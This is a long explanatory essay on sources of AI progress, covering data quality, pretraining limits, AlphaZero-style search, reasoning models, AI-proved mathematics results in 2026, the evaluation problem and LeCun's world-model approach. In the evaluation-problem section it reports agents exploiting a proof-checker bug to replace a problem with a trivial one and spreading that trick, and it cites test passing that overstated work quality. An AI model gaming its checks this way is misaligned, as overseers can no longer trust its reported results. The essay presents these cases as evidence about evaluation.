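This is about 1,300 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, it would reach this amount about four and a half years after GPT-4, in the second half of 2027. By coincidence, 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP is close to the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, the lowest of her six anchors. An overtrained model would use all the text with much less compute, since at 2,000 tokens per parameter it would need only 150 billion parameters.

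Better data selection has so far mattered more than most accounts of AI progress suggest. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't be compared fairly between models trained on different data. Better data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years.

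The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Its 2025 counterpart drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han warn that such filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less strictly filtered dataset. They add that much of the value of better model design lay in making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

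Developers can also train models on text that other models write, but this fails if done naively. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on the output of the one before, whose text degenerated into repetitive nonsense within nine generations. Rare information disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. If a fact turns up on average once in every 1,000 passages, a sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained on that sample can't pass it to the next model.

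The damage depends on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stays below a fixed limit if developers add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data.

Careful selection of training data can also make a model more capable. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 then beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, although it was far worse at recalling facts. A student model can surpass its teacher when developers filter the teacher's output, for instance by keeping only the solutions that reach the right answer, because the filter adds information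 that the teacher lacked. Filtering cannot supply facts about the world that nobody recorded. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training on what AI systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they consider its value a crucial open question. If it adds little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

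### Had pretraining reached its limit?

By late 2024, many researchers thought pretraining had nearly reached its limit. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. OpenAI's figures for the next year fit that view fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from them that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

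The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A bigger model therefore predicted better even in the years when scores were otherwise flat. Raschka had argued throughout that pretraining had become boring but had not plateaued, while reinforcement learning got the attention. He takes the 2026 figures as confirmation.

The figures do rule out the strong claim that base models had stopped improving for good. They don't rule out the weaker claim that human text is running out, because a graph of loss against time doesn't show how much of the training data was synthetic or how often the same text was repeated. The figures are also consistent with diminishing returns, since OpenAI may have achieved the steeper decline in loss through a much steeper rise in compute.

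The next few models should help decide between the explanations. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research and spare computing power. If the loss kept falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, catching up would be a much less plausible explanation.

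## From AlphaZero to proofs of open problems: search and reinforcement learning

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, even if they could have written something better. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a system can in principle learn to do better than anyone whose work it has seen. Some of the best-known early successes of reinforcement learning were in board games, where DeepMind combined it with search. By 2026, AI systems were using related methods to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

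### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go from nothing but the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

1. A neural network examines a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
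2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network guides the simulations and evaluates the positions they reach. The program then chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
3. After the game, an algorithm adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the actual result.

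The search usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone would. Training the network on those moves improves its proposals, which in turn help the search find still stronger moves.

Each simulation follows a rule for choosing which move to explore. At position s, it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ(b) N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move.
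- P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and the sum adds up the simulations for every move b at this position.
- c is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

Suppose 16 simulations have already passed through a position with three legal moves, and c is 1. The numbers here are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
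|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The network gave move C a low probability, but the one simulation that tried it reached a good position, so the next simulation tries it again. If that simulation returns a value of 0.6, C's total rises to 0.64 and the search keeps exploring it. If it returns −0.4, C's total drops to 0.14 and the search goes back to A.

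The training step then reduces the error

(z − v)² − Σ(a) π(a) × ln p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days and measured how much of the program's strength came from search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the program scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and the network alone scored 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

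They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours and went well beyond the human level by training on its own games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by almost the same method. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Genewein and colleagues conclude from such cases that more compute allows more search, but brute force fails in almost every realistic problem, and most breakthroughs come from searching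 more efficiently.

DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network on them. In this kind of learning, most of the computation can go into running the model to generate its training data.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also needed the exact rules to simulate moves and to decide who had won. Outside games, a planner would usually have to learn a model of its environment first.

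### Training compute and search can replace each other

A developer can make a program like AlphaZero stronger by training it for longer or by letting it search more before each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) compared the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

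Within the range where more training improved play, ten times as much training added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board needed about 120,000 times as much as the smallest.

With ten times as much training compute, a program could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

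Whether to use more compute for training or for search depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose one network takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 15 units of search per move, while another takes 10,000 units to train but needs only 1 unit per move to play equally well. After about 640 moves, the second network has used less compute in total. Heavy use therefore favours longer training, as it does for language models, but a mathematical conjecture needs only one proof, so it can make sense to use a lot of search on a single problem.

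*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. But these trends do not continue forever. In Jones's experiments, each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as he increased the amount of search, so a weak network gained less and less from more search.

### From board games to reasoning models

A language model can take the place of AlphaZero's network. Each token is then a move, and a complete solution is a finished game. Most writing can't be scored by a fixed rule, so developers began with tasks whose results they could check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests.

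*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an early, detailed account of this training. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers. The algorithm then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

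DeepSeek trained one version of the model, R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps. Its success rate on AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised this to 86.7%.

DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's tree search but could not make it work well. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the company found it hard to train a network to judge half-finished solutions. Many reasoning models instead search by making many separate attempts or by writing a long chain of thought, in which they can abandon one approach and try another.

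Repeated attempts help a great deal when a reliable check can pick out the right one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on software problems with automatic tests. One model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. For problems without an automatic check, they tried selecting the most common answer or the one a second model rated highest. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

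Reinforcement learning also shows diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training methods. Success on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly before levelling off. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. The curves were regular enough that the early part of a run of 100,000 chip-hours predicted the rest. Adding compute to a fixed method therefore eventually stops helping, though a ceiling on one set of problems does not limit what a better method or harder problems could achieve.

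Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but that their base models solved more when both had a very large number of attempts. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite after much longer training on more varied tasks. Its trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved. Both studies used small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

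Genewein and colleagues point out that training the next base model on a model's best answers would resemble how AlphaZero's network learned from its own search.

### Open problems in 2026

Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check a proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, verifies every step of a proof written in it, even if no person could have found that proof.

Progress in 2026 was very fast. Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes a flurry of minor results early in the year, followed by the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a solution that Smithsonian Magazine calls clever.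 As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving. A vortex then shrinks and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

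The system found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. The successful group had around 10,000 agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. People still directed the search. They gave groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for a fluid with no viscosity, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

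The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. Epoch AI equates a person's working day to 240,000 tokens, so this is about 540,000 working days, or more than 2,000 working years. Yet it is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's daily output in 2025. Each token from the newer model may take more computation, but a large AI company has enough hardware for many searches of this size.

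The proof settles the problem as the prize rules state it, but many mathematicians were more interested in the case of a fluid with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on that case on 20 November. They wrote it with AI's help, but had not yet released a numerical calculation that the argument depends on.

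OpenAI showed on 6 October that such results did not always require thousands of agents. After giving a model about 4,000 problems, it released 372 papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the papers solve their problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14. Each result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber can use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. The model completely solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each complete solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000.

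Mathematicians' reactions suggest that the model did more than search the literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique that he had carried from one field to another in his own research. The model did not invent this technique, but used it to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

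In November, AI helped settle two of the most important remaining questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge used internal versions of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with versions in Lean, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant without the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a modest number of additions and multiplications, but the number needed for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

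djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. It is strong evidence that AI now exceeds human mathematicians at settling well-defined questions, though 68 of the 100 problems remained open.

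### Whether success in proof carries over

Ord wrote in August, before the Navier–Stokes result, that automating proof would not automate mathematics. Many eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives calculating, and the profession survived when machines took over that work. He ranks asking good questions and opening new fields above proof.

He begins his argument about questions by noting that the statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them all would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions without considering most of the others. A question can also contain most of the information in a theorem, because a yes-or-no answer adds at most one bit.

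New fields may matter even more. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them. Ord points out that there is little evidence either way on whether AI can do such work, partly because nobody has a good test for it. Without a test, developers also lack a reward for training AI to do it.

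The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without these abilities, which shows how much it can achieve by solving well-defined problems. He thinks the abilities matter less in AI research, where a company mostly wants a method that measurably works and cares little about theory for its own sake. On this view, AI could speed up its own development even if Ord is right about mathematics.

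Counterexamples, which are often easy to check, made up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These counts do not support Patel's concession that AI has done disproportionately well at finding counterexamples.

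Proving theorems is also hard to separate from inventing concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls that a definition he had created became the key ingredient in his proof of a well-known conjecture. He values the definition far more than the proof, although the proof made his reputation. If difficult theorems often require new definitions, a system that proves enough of these theorems may learn to create useful definitions. But a definition that helps with one proof may never lead to a new field, and training that rewards only finished proofs gives no credit for ideas that become useful decades later.

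Genewein and colleagues discuss a related possibility, the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, so they might be unable to form fundamentally new ones. For example, a model trained only on science from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The 2026 proofs do not settle whether this barrier exists, because the models could draw on all of modern mathematics.

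Outside mathematics, success is often harder to define. Kucharski gives the example of a statistical model in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*. A computer can check that the model's code runs and gives the expected output, but someone still has to decide whether the assumptions are defensible and the design is appropriate.

A small METR study from August 2025, *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, measured this kind of gap by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing work was ready to use without changes, because of problems such as missing documentation and too few new tests. Models have improved enormously since, so the percentages are out of date. The study still shows that a score on an automatic check can overstate the quality of the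 work, especially when developers train models to pass that kind of check.

### The evaluation problem

AlphaZero always had a useful test of its play, however strong it became. The rules determined the winner exactly, and its opponent was a copy of itself that improved at the same rate. Lean checks proofs just as dependably. General intelligence has no similar test, a lack that Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Developers would need detailed, frequent feedback that covers every kind of ability and still works when the system is better than its human judges. Genewein and colleagues warn that without such feedback, improvement could stall or go in the wrong direction.

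A checker that is right most of the time may be enough for easy problems but not for hard ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of a model's 10,000 attempts are correct, about 99% of the accepted answers will be right. If only 10 are correct, the checker will also accept about 100 wrong answers, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right. Training on them would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Searching more on harder problems therefore requires a more accurate checker.

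*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that trustworthy feedback is a separate limit on progress, and that more compute cannot supply it. Models can generate unlimited text, but something outside the model has to establish whether the text is true. The paper also argues that imperfect rewards limit how far a system can improve itself. For long real-world tasks, Ding and Wang calculate that a chain of six steps, each 90% likely to succeed, succeeds only 53% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot retry, so a capable agent could do better. Ding and Wang, who work for Alibaba, recommend getting feedback from commercial supply networks, where a payment or delivery confirms the result.

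Even a formal proof checker leaves room for error. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checking system that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Even a checker that works correctly only verifies a proof of the statement it receives, which may not be the statement that mathematicians meant. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 papers, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

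AI could help with evaluation by writing new tests, or by competing against other AI systems as AlphaZero did against itself. One proposal is for one system to set problems for another to solve. It is unclear how to combine such contests into a practical measure of general intelligence, since a system could excel at the contests and little else. Genewein and colleagues also consider judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. These are harder to satisfy with a narrow trick, but the feedback is slow and sparse. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million finished games in three days, while a single laboratory experiment or clinical trial can take months or years.

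## LeCun's proposed architecture: world models and planning

Unlike AlphaZero, an AI that plans in a kitchen or a laboratory has no exact rules to work from, so it has to learn a model that predicts what its actions will do, which researchers call a world model. The best-known design built around one comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he proposed it. In a position paper, LeCun (2022) presented the design as a path towards machines that learn, reason and plan, and rejected next-word prediction as their core.

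LeCun's argument starts from how much a system can learn from each example. In slides for an April 2022 talk, he estimated that reinforcement learning provides a few bits of information for some examples, human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing or future part of a video provides millions. He therefore argues that a machine should learn most of what it knows by watching and use rewards sparingly.

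LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now has $1.03 billion for his company, AMI Labs, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he still considers large language models a dead end. AMI Labs has no public product plans, so the evidence for his design comes mostly from published research at Meta and universities.

### The six modules

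Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. Each is differentiable, which means an algorithm can work backwards from a bad result to find how each should change.

- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.
- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
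- The cost module gives a state one number for how undesirable it is. Rose-Hulman (2024), a set of university lecture notes, explains that this number has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed for good, while the critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
- The short-term memory stores current and predicted states with their costs.
- The actor searches for the series of actions with the lowest cost and carries it out.

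Suppose a household robot has to move a cup to the sink. The configurator sets the cost module to penalize plans that leave the cup on the counter, and the perception module locates the cup and the sink. The actor proposes two plans, pushing the cup along the counter and lifting it. The world model predicts that a pushed cup will probably fall, so the cost module might score pushing at 3.1 and lifting at 0.7. The actor chooses the plan with the lower score and starts to lift the cup. The memory records what happened and the resulting score, and the critic learns from this record.

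LeCun also describes a faster mode in which the actor reacts without planning. The system can train these reactions on the results of earlier planning, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its search.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained to predict the pixels of a video has to spend effort on details that no model could predict, such as exactly how each blade of grass in a field will move. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each piece of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network, the predictor, predicts the embedding of a hidden or future piece rather than its pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

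V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta trained in this way, learns by reducing the error

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

where x is a video with patches missing, y is the complete video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers over the missing patches. E′ is a second copy of the encoder.

The copy is meant to prevent a failure that researchers call collapse. If the encoder turned every video into a list of zeros, the predictor could always output zeros and make no errors, and neither network would have learned anything. Meta sets the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's past weights and never adjusts the copy directly to reduce the error, so training can't reduce the error just by changing the targets.

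Another remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. *LeWorldModel* (2026), by LeCun and co-authors, trains the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, without a second copy of the encoder. According to *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), LeWorldModel's training minimises the prediction error plus a term that keeps the embeddings from becoming constant.

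Some independent evidence suggests that predicting embeddings is a good choice. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports a study of what video models represent internally. The study found that training a model to predict, rather than to reconstruct its input, made its embeddings informative about actions. One drawback, according to the survey, is that nobody can look at an embedding and see what the model expects to happen.

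### Robots that plan with V-JEPA 2

Meta first trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder learned how scenes change, but the videos came without action data, so it couldn't learn how a robot's movements would affect a scene. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded positions. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the embedding of the next frame from the current frame and a proposed movement.

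A person gives the robot its goal as a picture. The robot then plans as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw hundreds of random movements, or series of movements, and predict the embedding that each would lead to.
3. Keep those whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's, and draw new candidates similar to them.
4. Repeat the previous two steps several times, make the first movement of the best plan, take a new picture and start again.

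Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million robot demonstrations. Each figure is an average over both laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
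| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers had made the last task easier. They supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the robot switched between goals on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

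The experiment tests only part of LeCun's design. V-JEPA 2-AC has perception, a world model and a simple actor, but its cost is just the distance to a goal image. It has no critic, and people did the work LeCun assigns to a configurator.

Planning with embeddings is also much faster than planning with generated video. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds on one graphics chip to evaluate 8,000 candidate movements and choose one. Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, took four minutes to evaluate 800, which is 150 times as long per candidate (0.3 seconds against 0.002). Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never completed the pick-and-place task.

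### Planning further ahead

Longer plans are harder because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Many tasks also require a robot to move away from its goal at first. If the goal picture shows a cup on the far side of a table, an arm that only tries to match the picture may go straight there without picking up the cup first.

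LeCun's paper proposed planning at several levels of detail. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, tests this with two world models that share one set of embeddings. The slower one predicts the results of sequences of movements and produces an intermediate goal. The faster one plans individual movements towards that goal.

V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place trial when given only a picture of the final state. Adding the second level raised its success rate to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box, in 50 trials each. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, hierarchical planning helped more when the goal was farther away. It raised success from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away.

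Like search with an unreliable checker, this method can select options that score well but work poorly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a second level to LeWorldModel and found that an unrestricted search often picked intermediate goals that scored well under the model but were poor targets for the robot. When the search was restricted to movements like those in the training data, hierarchical planning again outperformed single-level planning, by 14.7% at the longest distance.

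More computing power also helps, up to a point. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Abilities appeared in a consistent order in simulation as training compute increased:

| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | 10^20 FLOP |
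| Moving while holding an object | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10^21 FLOP |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10^22 FLOP |

The largest runs used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 220 times less than GPT-4. That might suggest there is plenty of room to grow, but the models' prediction error is already close to a floor. On video from a real robot, the fitted formula is

L(C) = 0.218 + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

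where C is training compute and A, α and γ are constants. By this formula, the error above the floor falls from roughly 0.07 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.005 at 10^23, so another tenfold increase would remove almost nothing. The floor is not permanent. When Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and used sharper images, it came down. But better data and methods now matter more than extra compute for this design, whereas language models have continued to benefit from both.

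On a real robot given a single goal picture, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. The hierarchical planner did far better at picking and placing, with much less training data. The two experiments used different set-ups, but the gap suggests that how a system plans can matter more than the size of its world model.

### Generative world models

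Other companies train world models that do produce video. Google DeepMind's Genie series turns a prompt into an environment a user can move around in. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, runs at 24 frames a second and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes. *Atlas* (2026), from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, generates up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user chooses.

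| System | What it predicts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Embeddings | One movement at a time in the speed test |
| Hierarchical planner | Embeddings, at two speeds | Trained on robot sequences of up to four seconds |
| RoboJEPA | Embeddings | Trained on up to ten steps, with demonstrations of a minute in simulation |
| Atlas | Video | Up to a minute |
| Genie 3 | Interactive video | A few minutes |

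The times in the table measure different things. A video can look convincing for minutes without being accurate enough for a robot to rely on, as the Cosmos result shows. Generative models may be more useful for letting another AI practise before it acts in the real world. People can also see what these models predict.

Some robot systems combine video prediction and control in one network. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cautions that when such a system improves, it may have learned better representations of what it sees without using its predictions to reason while it acts.

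### Whether language models already have a world model

The objection that words alone are not enough to learn meaning is older than language models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses it in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018). He imagines someone who speaks no Korean trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Korean. A person might guess some meanings from their knowledge of human life, but an alien could not, because the dictionary defines every word only with other words.

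The opposing view is that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced the text. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello, which is far simpler than the physical world. The training data contained only lists of moves and never showed the board. They still found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

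*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that vision models and language models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow. It proves that, under certain assumptions, two models trained separately on images and text would learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that text contains no information about what words refer to.

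The same paper also supports LeCun's position, because next-word prediction was an inefficient way to make a model similar to vision models. A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany web images, scored 0.184 for this similarity, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. Training on texts about images probably gave the smaller model an advantage, and a model can be similar to a vision model without being able to plan.

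Robot tests give mixed results. Models such as π0.5 start from a pretrained vision-language model and learn to output movements from written instructions. In the RoboJEPA experiments, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place trials, about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter world model, but it never lifted an object when asked to. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its robot training data. The world model doesn't have that problem because it works from a picture instead of written instructions.

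In software, language models already complete tasks that take people hours, far longer than any task these robots can manage. But Genewein and colleagues write that current models struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments.

LeCun may therefore be right that training on text leaves something out, but success on such long tasks is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are a dead end. The two approaches can also be combined. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, the combined system set records for models of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos, even though the encoder had been trained without any text.

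### The abstraction barrier

Better perception might not be enough to overcome the abstraction barrier, the possible inability of AI to form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues credit this hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts because an experiencing agent first has to connect physical reality to symbols. On this view, AI's rapid progress on tests shows mastery of human knowledge but is little evidence of whether AI will go beyond it.

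The JEPA experiments rule out the broad hypothesis that a model needs labels or text to form useful abstractions. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from raw video without either. A small classifier added to it could then name the action in a clip 77% of the time on a standard test of motion, so the encoder had evidently formed useful abstractions on its own. But people filmed and selected the videos, and the test used human categories. Nobody has shown that a world model found a scientific concept that people lacked.

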